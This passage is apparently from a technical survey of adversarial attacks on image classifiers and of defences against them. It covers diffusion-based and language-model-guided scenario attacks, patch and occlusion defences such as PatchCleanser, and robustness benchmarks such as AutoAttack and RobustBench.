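Raising μ from 0 to 0.5 increased the attack's average success rate across nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5%. But at high values, some pictures showed both objects and others showed only the banana. Collins and colleagues therefore chose μ = 0.2 after looking through the results, although 0.5 would have been the better choice by success rate alone.

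Other gradient methods start from an existing photograph. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) runs the diffusion process backwards to find the photograph's latent code and then changes that code. Its researchers also tried changing the numerical encoding of the text prompt, but the attacks hardly worked on other classifiers. Written instructions also make the search harder, because one sentence fits many different pictures and the best direction for the attack can change from step to step. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) stabilises the search by roughly predicting where the generation process is heading.

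### Searching over written instructions

All these methods need the gradients of the target or of a substitute. An attacker who can only query the target can search over words instead. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to choose the words of a prompt for a text-to-image model. The method works even with commercial generators, and it produces a new picture. *LANCE* (2023) instead starts from a given photograph. A language model alters the photograph's caption, and a diffusion editor changes the photograph to match.

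Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, combine editing with feedback from the target. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack needs the target's score for every class but no gradients, and it works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemma 4 E4B, receives the photograph, its correct label and a record of earlier attempts. It writes three editing instructions, one each for the background, the weather or atmosphere, and the material or colour of surfaces. Its own instructions tell it not to replace the object or name another class.
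2. An image editor, FLUX.2 [klein], applies each instruction to the original photograph, always with the same random seed.
3. The attacker queries the target on each picture and computes J, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The picture is misclassified if J is positive.
4. The program takes the instruction with the highest J and adds the others one at a time, joining them with "and". It keeps an addition only if J rises.
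5. Whenever J is positive, Gemma compares the picture with the original. It rejects the picture if the main object has changed or the edit looks implausible, and the reason goes into the record.
6. If no picture has passed, Gemma writes more specific versions of the best instruction and avoids what the others had in common. The best combination carries over to the next round. The search ends after 100 queries.

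Suppose a photograph of a school bus starts at J = −0.6. A mountain road brings J to −0.3, fog to −0.1 and faded grey paint to −0.45. The program starts with the fog, which raises J the most. Fog and a mountain road together give −0.02, so the program keeps the road, and adding the paint gives +0.08. The picture then goes to the verifier. The editor draws each combination from the original photograph, so the fog in the last picture may differ from the fog in the picture that scored −0.1. This does not invalidate a success, because the program measures the score of every picture, but it makes the effects of the instructions harder to add up.

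The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. MCGAttack is an older query-based method that learns from substitute classifiers beforehand. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Target | Scenario attack | Average queries | MCGAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.8% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
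| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

The first round takes at most five queries, so a typical success came within the first few rounds. The comparison with MCGAttack is uneven, because MCGAttack makes small changes to pixels while the scenario attack may replace the whole background. This wider range of allowed changes probably explains much of the difference. The speed advantage is easier to accept. The scenario attack took 26 seconds per image and needed no training, while MCGAttack took about 1,050 seconds per image after 19 hours of training.

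The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest to attack. They come from 2017 and 2018 research and were trained against single-step pixel noise, before training with PGD became standard, so these results are little evidence of how current defences would perform.

### How much of the error comes from the search

A success rate of 90% can include images that the classifier already got wrong, images that it would have got wrong after any edit, and images for which the search found a specific weakness. The first group probably adds little to the rates in the table above. If all 1,000 images had been counted, each rate would be a multiple of 0.1%, but the unrounded rate for ConvNeXt is 87.22%. Song, Go and Jung must therefore have left some images out, most likely those that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

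The effect of editing itself is harder to estimate because the published comparisons do not include neutral edits. As with worst-of-k sampling, repeated attempts alone can produce a high success rate. If each random edit fooled the classifier 20% of the time, nine independent edits would succeed at least once on 87% of images. Edits of the same photograph are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. The researchers also tested a version without guided proposals or combinations and report that it succeeded clearly less often, which suggests that the guidance helps.

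Two further experiments help separate general difficulty from specific weaknesses. In the first, the researchers tested other classifiers on the edited images that had fooled one classifier. In the second, they applied the successful instructions for each class, unchanged, to 50 new photographs per class, 21,500 in all. The table gives the error rates for the three classifiers they used as sources.

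| Source of the edits | Same images: Swin | Same images: ConvNeXt | Same images: Vision Mamba | New images: Swin | New images: ConvNeXt | New images: Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Swin | 89.3% | 47.1% | 53.1% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| Attack on ConvNeXt | 50.7% | 87.2% | 52.4% | 36.9% | 34.6% | 40.8% |
| Attack on Vision Mamba | 43.8% | 39.1% | 90.9% | 34.9% | 31.5% | 39.4% |

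On the same images, each classifier failed far more often on edits chosen to fool it than on edits chosen to fool another classifier. About 40 percentage points of the failure rate therefore depend on targeting that particular classifier. The remaining 40 to 50 points come partly from weaknesses that the classifiers share, but also from damage done by the editor and labels that no longer apply to the edited images.

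On new images, this advantage disappears. Swin failed about as often with instructions found against ConvNeXt as with those found against Swin itself, and the instructions found against Vision Mamba were the least effective of the three sets against it. Song, Go and Jung conclude that classifiers have reusable weaknesses to certain natural changes. The numbers fit equally well with the simpler explanation that heavily edited photographs are harder for every classifier.

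The second experiment also compared the full guided search with weaker versions. Averaged over 11 classifiers, the full search produced error rates of 42% to 44%, depending on the source. Without combinations the rates were 35% to 37%, and without guidance or combinations they were 27% to 31%. Much of the error therefore remains without guidance. However, even the weakest version does not show how often neutral edits cause errors, because each of its instructions had already fooled a classifier on at least one photograph.

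The scoring also favours the full search. If an attack finds no successful instruction for a class, all 50 photographs of that class count as zero errors. Suppose two searches find equally harmful instructions, which cause 43% error in the classes they work on, but one search finds them for every class and the other for only 70% of classes. The searches would score 43% and 30%, which is close to the published gap. Comparing error rates only on classes where both searches succeeded would show whether the guided instructions are really better.

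The error rates here include photographs that the classifier already misclassified before editing. With instructions found against Swin, ResNet-50 was wrong on 49.5% of the new images after the full search and 33.4% after the unguided one. In the patch experiments of Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, a ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The two networks and sets of images may differ, but a large part of both the 49.5% and the 33.4% is probably unrelated to the edits. Running the same photographs through the editor with an instruction to change nothing, and then with randomly chosen instructions, would settle most of these questions.

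### Checking that the label still applies

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) turned the informal rules that earlier papers and contests used for unrestricted attacks into a definition. The original image must have exactly one correct label, and the model must predict it. After the change, most people must still choose that label while the model predicts another. People must also rate the changed images as about as real as the originals.

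The last condition, realism, is separate from label preservation. An edit can add an obviously fake snowstorm to a photo of a bus without changing the correct label, or make the label wrong by turning the bus into a realistic tram. Fazlija and colleagues tested only realism. They asked 346 people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and required the average ratings for real and attacked images to differ by no more than 0.2. Three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models all failed. This is a serious problem for an attacker who must avoid suspicion, but the ratings don't show whether the labels were still correct.

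Collins and colleagues checked the labels by showing 22 people 60 NatADiff pictures each and asking whether each picture contained the true class, the attacker's class or neither. People saw the true class in 91% of cases, the attacker's in 7% and neither in 2%. The pictures came from 148 classes chosen because they are easy to recognise, so people might see the true class less often in the other 852. The study included no pictures generated without an attack, so it is unclear how often the attack, rather than the generator, kept people from seeing the true class. Collins and colleagues note that an attacker could inspect the pictures and discard the bad ones, but a published success rate still has to exclude them.

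Song, Go and Jung describe no human check for the scenario attack. Gemma both writes the instructions and verifies the results, so it may miss the same problem twice. For example, it might write an instruction to give a red fox a thick white winter coat. The result would be a plausible animal in the same pose, but the best label may now be Arctic fox, which is also an ImageNet class. The researchers do check for instructions that name another class, which occurred in 0.9% to 6.5% of cases, and they counted a case as a failure if the target then predicted that class. This check would not catch the fox example, because its instruction names no other class.

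The search also makes invalid pictures more common among its successes than among all edits. Suppose that 10 of every 100 edits spoil the object, and that the classifier changes its answer on all 10 of those and on 9 of the 90 good edits. The search then has 19 apparent successes, of which 10 are invalid. A verifier that catches 8 of the 10 and never rejects a good edit leaves 11 successes, and 2 of them, or 18%, are still invalid.

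Editors may spoil far fewer pictures than that. For *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026), three researchers each checked 100 pictures in which an earlier FLUX editor had placed a person in a new cultural setting. After automatic filtering, the person was missing from 0.3% of them, and the setting was unclear in 4.3%. But these pictures weren't chosen because they fooled a classifier, and it is easier to see that a person is present than to tell a red fox from an Arctic fox.

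Researchers have a practical way to run the missing check. In *Dataset Interfaces* (2023), online workers viewed grids of 48 generated pictures and marked every one that showed a given class. Five workers saw each grid, and a picture's score was the share of them who marked it. A separate task asked whether the intended change, such as snow, was present. If the grids for the scenario attack also included the original photographs and neutral edits, the same workers could show how often an edited picture no longer shows its labelled class, and how much more often this happens when an attacker chooses the instruction.

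## Defences and guarantees

Adversarial training against pixel noise prepares a model for small changes to every pixel, whereas a sticker makes large changes to a few. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether such training still helps against attacks that cover part of an object. They used digital versions of two attacks that earlier researchers had carried out with real objects. In one, the attacker optimises a pattern on glasses frames, which cover 6.5% of a face photograph. In the other, the attacker optimises several small stickers on a stop sign.

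Adversarial training made face classifiers only a little more robust to glasses attacks. The most robust classifier trained this way was less than 40% accurate under the stronger attacks. It also recognised fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary network.

Wu and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. This method provides a certificate, a proof that no member of a stated threat set changes the answer on a given image. The threat set here is an L2 ball of radius

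r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The researchers used 1,000 noisy copies per image. If all of them give the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and r is about 2.5σ, or 2.5 for the strongest noise they tried. The glasses cover about 9,800 colour values, and changing each by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of about 30. The certificate therefore doesn't apply to the glasses, and accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak versions of the attack.

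### Training with rectangles

Wu and colleagues then trained networks on a simple occlusion attack, which works in two stages:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image in steps of a few pixels, run the model at each position, and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Fix the rectangle there and optimise its pattern by PGD. The limit on the change is so loose that nearly any pattern is possible.

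Separating the stages saves a great deal of computation, because PGD runs at one position instead of hundreds. But the search can then miss the strongest attack, since the position where a grey card hides the most evidence may not be the best one for a misleading pattern.

The table compares the resulting networks with the others. The face columns show accuracy when an adversarial patch covered 10%, 20% or 25% of the picture. Wu and colleagues chose each method's best settings separately for signs and faces.

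| Training | Ordinary road signs | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, 10% | Faces, 20% | Faces, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 25% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Against pixel noise | 97.0% | 42.5% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| With rectangles | 92.5% | 90.5% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

The rectangles used in the face training covered about 10% of the image. The protection held for patches of twice that area but mostly disappeared when patches covered 25% of the image. It also extended to other shapes, including triangles and a heart that covered 8% of the face.

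The sticker result is somewhat uncertain because the test set had only 40 stop signs, and 90.5% was the best of four versions that differed in the number of PGD steps during training. The other three reached 79% to 88.5%, well above randomised smoothing. Both attacks used a fixed outline, so the attacker couldn't move the stickers or the glasses.

Rectangle training did not protect face recognition against pixel noise. With noise of up to 4/255 per colour value, accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 1.7% for the standard network. On road signs, rectangle training raised accuracy under the same noise from 61.6% to 77.1%.

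### Cheaper ways to choose positions

For a square of 70 by 70 pixels and steps of 5 pixels, the first stage needs 961 runs of the model per training image. To reduce this number, Wu and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss once for the unaltered image, added up its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and ran the model only for the 30 rectangles with the highest totals, or 10 for the smaller road signs.

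A shortlist of positions based on the gradient can leave out the worst one, because the gradient measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in each pixel, not the effect of covering it. On stop signs with stickers, accuracy was 84% with the shortlist and 90.5% with the full search. But the shortlist lowered accuracy on ordinary signs less, to 95.8% rather than 92.5%.

Choosing positions at random takes even less computation. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) tested this on systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The score is the probability that the system rates a genuine pair as more similar than an attacked pair of different people, where 0.5 is chance. Under the glasses attack, a network trained with random positions scored 0.70, and one trained with the gradient shortcut scored 0.84.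 The network trained with random positions had overfitted, so its loss on new faces rose during training.

Arvinte and colleagues then made the training pairs harder by using a generator that keeps the pose, hair and background of one photograph but replaces the face with another person's. This prevents the network from telling people apart by their pose. With these pairs, random positions were enough, and the score rose to 0.87. Training took 11 hours instead of 25, but the generator had taken another 14, so the method saves time only if someone reuses the generator.

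Neither version did well against people trying to avoid recognition rather than impersonate someone else. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the version with the generator caught 25.2% of these attempts, and the version with the gradient shortcut caught 19.8%. Avoiding recognition is an untargeted attack, which is usually easier than impersonating a particular person.

### Limiting how many features a patch can reach

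High accuracy under a particular attack doesn't rule out a stronger one. Certified defences give a proof instead, and most of the early ones for patches relied on small receptive fields, as Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, explain. PatchGuard, which STROKE attacked, is one of these. If each local feature depends on a window r pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can touch at most

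⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose r = 17, s = 8 and p = 32. The patch then reaches at most a block of 6 by 6 features out of 26 by 26, or about 5% of them. In an ordinary deep network, nearly every feature depends on most of the image, so the patch could influence them all.

In a simple version of the defence, each feature contributes zero or more points of evidence to each class. For every class, the program finds the 6 by 6 block with the most evidence, deletes it, and adds up the rest. It then picks the class with the highest remaining total.

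Suppose a photograph of a bus has 100 points of evidence for "bus" and 40 for "tram", and no block holds more than 12 points for "bus". A patch can erase at most 12 points for "bus", and deleting a block removes at most 12 more, so at least 76 remain. The patch can add any amount of evidence for "tram", but only inside its own block. The program deletes the block with the most evidence for "tram", which contains at least as much as the patch's block, so at most 40 points for "tram" remain. The answer is therefore still "bus", whatever the patch's pattern or position.

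PatchGuard's network has to recognise objects from small, separate pieces, which lowers its accuracy on unattacked images. When set up for patches covering 2% of the image, it correctly classified only 54.6% of unattacked ImageNet photographs.

### Hiding the patch with masks

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, because it changes the image instead of the network. It relies on a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them completely hides any permitted patch:

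1. Apply each mask in turn and run the classifier. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority. Leave its mask in place, apply every mask again as a second one, and run the classifier on these images.
3. If all the answers with two masks match the minority answer, return it. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

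For a patch p pixels wide and k masks on a row of n pixels, the masks start s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart and are m = p + s − 1 pixels wide. With a 20-pixel row, a 2-pixel patch and four masks, s = 5 and m = 6. Mask A covers pixels 0 to 5, B covers 5 to 10, C covers 10 to 15, and D covers 14 to 19 because it has to stop at the end of the row. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least one pixel, so a 2-pixel patch always fits inside one of them.

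Suppose the classifier outputs "bus" for the clean row under each single mask and each pair of masks, ten images in all. An attacker then puts a patch on pixels 7 and 8. Only mask B covers both pixels, so the attacker may control the outputs under A, C and D. Suppose these are "lorry", "tram" and "tram". The output under B is still "bus", because the row under B looks the same with or without the patch.

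In the first round, most masks give "tram", but mask A gives "lorry" and mask B, which hides the patch, gives "bus". The program tests "lorry" by keeping A and adding each of the other masks in turn. Adding B changes the answer to "bus", so "lorry" fails. The program then tests "bus" by keeping B. Every second mask gives "bus", so the program returns it. No other patch of this size can make the program return a wrong answer. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because one mask hides the patch and gives the right answer. In the second round, adding that mask makes any wrong minority answer fail, while the right answer always passes.

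The certificate for a photograph is therefore a check that the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, six masks in each direction give 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each with four times the area of the patch. The check runs the classifier 666 times, once for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs. The defence itself usually needs only 36 runs, because the classifier's answers under the single masks tend to agree when the image has not been attacked.

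Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report the following for a square patch anywhere in the image:

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16 | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
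| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

The defence lowered the vision transformer's ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. With fewer masks, it took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3% of images for a 2% patch. Using fewer masks means each must be larger, and the classifier makes more mistakes.

The check needs the correct label, so it works on a labelled test set but not on a new photograph. A certified accuracy of 62.1% is an estimate of the share of new images that would be safe, but it doesn't identify which ones. *MRCert* (2026) aims to issue certificates after deployment, for images that may already contain a patch.

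### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser was still the state-of-the-art baseline in *CertMask* (2025), which looks for a more efficient set of masks and tests the same patch sizes on ImageNet.

The largest recent improvement came from training the classifier to tolerate masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, the defence certified only 1.7% of images for one network and 4.8% for another. These rates may be so much lower than on ImageNet because two large masks can easily hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. Training with masks raised the certified rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

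Under an actual adversarial patch, the two retrained networks were 80.9% and 85.7% accurate with the defence. The patch had been optimised against the undefended network, so an attacker who targets the defence could reduce accuracy further. For the first network, accuracy under the worst possible patch is between 53.5% and 80.9%. The original PatchCleanser was slightly worse than no defence in this test (72.8% accuracy compared with 76.1% for one network), because the ordinary networks misclassified many masked signs.

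Another way to certify more images is to weaken the guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the model's k highest-scoring answers. In tests on three datasets, its method still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples when the patch size reached 96 pixels. This guarantee is useful for a system that passes several suggestions to a person, but less useful for a car that has to act on one answer.

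### Attacks outside the guarantee

PatchCleanser's proof covers every pattern and every position, but only for patches that fit under a mask. The defender must therefore set limits on the size, shape and number of patches in advance. If the defender underestimates the size, the proof no longer holds. Overestimating it keeps the proof valid but lowers certified accuracy. Masks designed for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels also hide one of 32 by 32, but certified accuracy with the vision transformer is 46.1% at the larger size, compared with 62.1% at the smaller.

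Certified accuracy depends on a patch's shape as well as its area. A square covering 1% of the image is 22 pixels wide, but a rectangle of the same area can be a thin strip across the whole picture. Xiang and colleagues used six mask shapes to cover all such rectangles. On 500 test images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area.

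Each additional patch makes the guarantee harder to obtain. To cover two patches with masks, the defence has to try every combination of two masks, and certification has to check every combination of up to four. With 36 masks, certifying an image takes 66,711 model runs, compared with 666 for one patch. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of images against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%.

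STROKE used about 21 separate strokes for the same 2%. Hiding them all could take 21 masks, and the certificate would have to allow for 42. Only 36 are available, so the classifier would have to recognise a completely covered image. Smaller masks would leave more of the object visible but create far too many combinations to check. PatchGuard's proof doesn't apply either, because scattered strokes can affect features in many separate blocks.

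Changes to the whole scene are further outside the guarantee. An image editor that turns a street into a snowfield changes pixels on every side of the bus, and often the light on the bus as well, so any mask that hides all these changes also hides the bus. The proof still applies to a small object far from the bus if the object fits under one mask, because the masks together cover the whole image.

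### Certificates for fixed occluders and rotations

If the occluder's appearance is fixed, the simplest way to get a certificate is to test every position. For the grey card of 32 by 32 pixels, testing all 37,249 positions takes 37 seconds at 1,000 images per second. If the model is right at all of them, no whole-pixel placement of that card can fool it. Two identical cards have about 694 million combinations of positions, which would take eight days to test.

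PatchCleanser needs only 666 runs of the classifier to certify the image against a grey card and every other pattern of that size. However, the guarantee applies to the defended system, and it requires the classifier to label the image correctly under masks much larger than the card. A photograph can therefore fail PatchCleanser's check even if no grey card makes the original classifier mislabel it.

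Interval bounds are another way to account for all patterns. The program gives every covered pixel the range from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of possible values after each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest for any other, the image is certified. The ranges tend to become very wide because the calculation ignores how the values depend on each other. For example, if one pixel has the value a and its neighbour 1 − a, their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, a network trained to keep the ranges narrow had a certified accuracy of 30.8% on CIFAR-10 for a patch covering 2.4% of the image, and an accuracy of only 47.8% without an attack. They considered the method computationally infeasible for ImageNet.

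The same calculation can cover rotations if the program divides the range of angles into narrow slices and finds each pixel's darkest and brightest values within each slice. The slices have to be very narrow because a turn of one degree moves the corner of a 224 by 224 image by 2.8 pixels, enough to change a pixel near a sharp edge from black to white. The calculation also lets each pixel vary independently within its range, even though a rotation moves all the pixels together.

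A bound on how fast the classifier's margin (its lead for the right class) changes with angle avoids this problem. If the margin is M at one angle and changes by at most K per degree, it stays positive for M/K degrees on either side. For example, if K = 0.5 and the margin is at least 0.2 at every tested angle, each test covers 0.8°, and about 75 tests cover the range from −30° to 30°.

The number of runs grows quickly with each added parameter. Suppose the attacker can also shift the picture in two directions, and each shift can change the margin as much over its range as the rotation can. The possible changes from the three parameters add up, so each range needs three times as many points. That makes 225³, or about 11.4 million runs, which take more than three hours for one photograph. The guarantee also requires a proof of the value of K, but GeoRobust only estimates it.

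Training against rotations takes much less computation and can work well, though it gives no guarantee for angles between those tested. Yang and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 results appeared earlier, also trained networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Accuracy under the grid search was 18.9% with standard training, 82.6% with random rotations and shifts, and 90.4% with training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. Penalising differences between the outputs for the original and transformed images raised it to 92.7%.

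Accuracy on unaltered house numbers also rose, from 95.5% to 96.1%. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the most robust classifier is also the most accurate one if transforming an image never changes its correct label. A finite training set doesn't guarantee this, and on CIFAR-10 the same method lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.1% to 90.4%.

### Patches unseen in training

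A certificate covers even patterns that nobody has invented yet. Defences trained on example patches have no such guarantee, and recent tests show that they can fail on new patches.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained simple classifiers on the features of existing networks to detect whether an image contains an adversarial patch. When the classifiers were trained on one of ten patches and tested on the same one, the best was right 99.3% of the time on COCO photographs and 99.0% on ImageNet. When they were tested on the other nine patches, a different classifier did best, averaging 79.9% and 76.9%, and the previous best was among those whose accuracy fell the most. Adding random noise to the images lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 percentage points.

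Each of these detectors was trained on only one patch, so training on more patches might help. Results depended on which patch was used, and the most useful one gave about 85% on COCO. However, none of the patches had been optimised to escape detection, as a real attacker's might be.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, ran the harder test of attacking a model again after training it. They trained a YOLOv5 object detector on images with 50 adversarial patches, mixed with an equal number of clean images. The table shows the share of objects the detector missed.

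| Patch on the test images | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patches used in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches optimised against the trained detector | not applicable | 58.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the training made the detector substantially more robust, but the improvement against new patches was only 3.3 percentage points. Before training, random noise already made the detector miss more than half of the objects, so most of the damage came from something other than the optimised pattern.

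The low figures after training are also doubtful. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of detection quality, the trained detector scored 0.755 on images with familiar patches but 0.468 on clean ones. A patch should not make objects easier to find, so the two tests probably used different images, and the patched ones may have included training images.

The networks of Wu and colleagues held up much better when attacked again after training. One likely reason is that their training kept generating new attacks on the current network, whereas Lee and colleagues used a fixed collection. A network can learn to ignore 50 particular patterns without becoming much harder to fool with another. Generating new patches throughout training would be very slow for Lee and colleagues' detector, since even their faster method took about four and a half hours per patch.

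## What a robustness score measures and leaves out

A certificate and an attack limit the same unknown quantity from opposite sides, as they did for the road-sign networks trained with masks. That quantity is the true robust accuracy: the share of test images x for which the model gives the right answer on every member of the threat set B(x). The set is usually far too large to test in full. An attack tests some of its members, so every image it breaks is certainly vulnerable, but an image that survives might fall to a better search. With a certificate it is the other way round. Every image it covers is certainly robust, but an image it doesn't cover may be robust too. Therefore

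certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

### Working with the two limits

Suppose an attack makes a model wrong on 40 of 100 test images, including any the model already misclassified, and a certificate proves that no attack in the threat set can make it wrong on 35 others. The true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%, and 25 images remain undecided. A stronger attack that breaks 10 of the undecided images lowers the upper limit to 50%. A tighter proof that covers 5 more images raises the lower limit to 40%. If an attack seems to break a certified image, the proof or the code contains a mistake, or the attack and the certificate used different threat sets.

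The two limits form an interval only if the threat sets match or one contains the other. If every image in set A also belongs to set B, a successful attack within A is also a successful attack within B, and a certificate for B also holds for A. A certificate for L2 noise and an attack with stickers do not form an interval, because neither set contains the other.

The interval also describes only these 100 images. As an estimate for new images, the upper limit of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Testing more images reduces that error but does not bring the two limits closer together.

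Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, so it can rank two models in the wrong order. If one model is 60% accurate under an attack and another is 55% accurate, their true robust accuracies could be 30% and 50%. Engstrom and colleagues found such a reversal for rotated images when they replaced the gradient attack with a grid search.

An experiment can sometimes show that its own search missed errors. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the L1 norm of the noise, which is the total size of the changes to the colour values, and then also capped the change to any single value. The cap only removes images from the threat set, so it cannot raise the true success rate of the best possible attack. Yet the measured success rate of one gradient attack on a vision transformer rose from 63.5%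 to 67.25% under a cap of 4/255. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed a successful change on at least 3.75% of the images. The capped runs also used a different projection step, which may explain some of the improvement, but the uncapped figure was too low either way.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A defence can look strong simply because its inventors attacked it badly. To reduce this risk, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four pixel-noise attacks:

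- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss
- the same method with a loss based on differences between the class scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a random search that repaints square regions and needs only the model's scores

Changing the loss matters when a model is extremely confident, because its cross-entropy loss is then so close to zero that the computer may round the gradient to zero. The other loss divides one gap between scores by another, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

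An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein report that some of the attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, but that at least one always works well. Attacks with similar overall results can also break different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 60, each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 40%. The attacks' settings are the same for every model, dataset and norm, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing them poorly.

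*RobustBench* (2020) describes a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack and a library of the defended models, which other researchers can attack again. The leaderboard fixes the norm and the bound, for example L∞ noise of up to 4/255 on ImageNet. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and it listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known robust accuracy. The second figure is useful because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence, but a researcher who studies the defence may find a stronger attack and lower the upper limit on the model's robust accuracy.

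In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues show how much a stronger search can change a score. They tested DINOv2 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, first with ordinary PGD and then with two of the self-adjusting PGD attacks.

| Largest change per colour value | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, stronger attacks | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, stronger attacks |
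|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 33.8% |
| 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 18.4% |

Under PGD, DINOv2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points when the noise was allowed to become four times as large, which suggests that the search was stuck and did not use the higher limit. The adversarially trained network lost 22.9 points over the same range, and switching to stronger attacks made much less difference to its accuracy than to DINOv2's.

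RobustBench was still the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). It lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy these models lose compared with undefended ones. *VanillaBench* adds undefended models for comparison. The newest robust models come closer to them in ordinary accuracy than early ones did, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

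The ranking also depends on the chosen noise level. If model A is 60% accurate at a bound of 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, while model B is 50% and 35% accurate, A ranks higher at 4/255 and B ranks higher at 8/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that rankings often changed with the bound. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2 noise, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞ noise. Models with nearly equal scores swap places easily, so a change of rank need not mean a large change in robustness. Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against noise level.

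They also built sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful change and let the evaluator choose the number of queries. With 4,000 queries, their L2 attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Their L1 attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

Scionis and colleagues judge how close an attack comes to the worst case by comparing it with the best result from their whole collection of attacks. This can expose a weak attack, but if every attack in the collection misses the same error, the best result will not reveal it. Only a certificate can rule out such an error. The collection also contains only pixel-noise attacks. Its L0 attacks, which change a few values by any amount, come closest to occlusion, and Scionis and colleagues note that existing benchmarks omit such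 sparse changes.

### When robustness to one attack costs robustness to another

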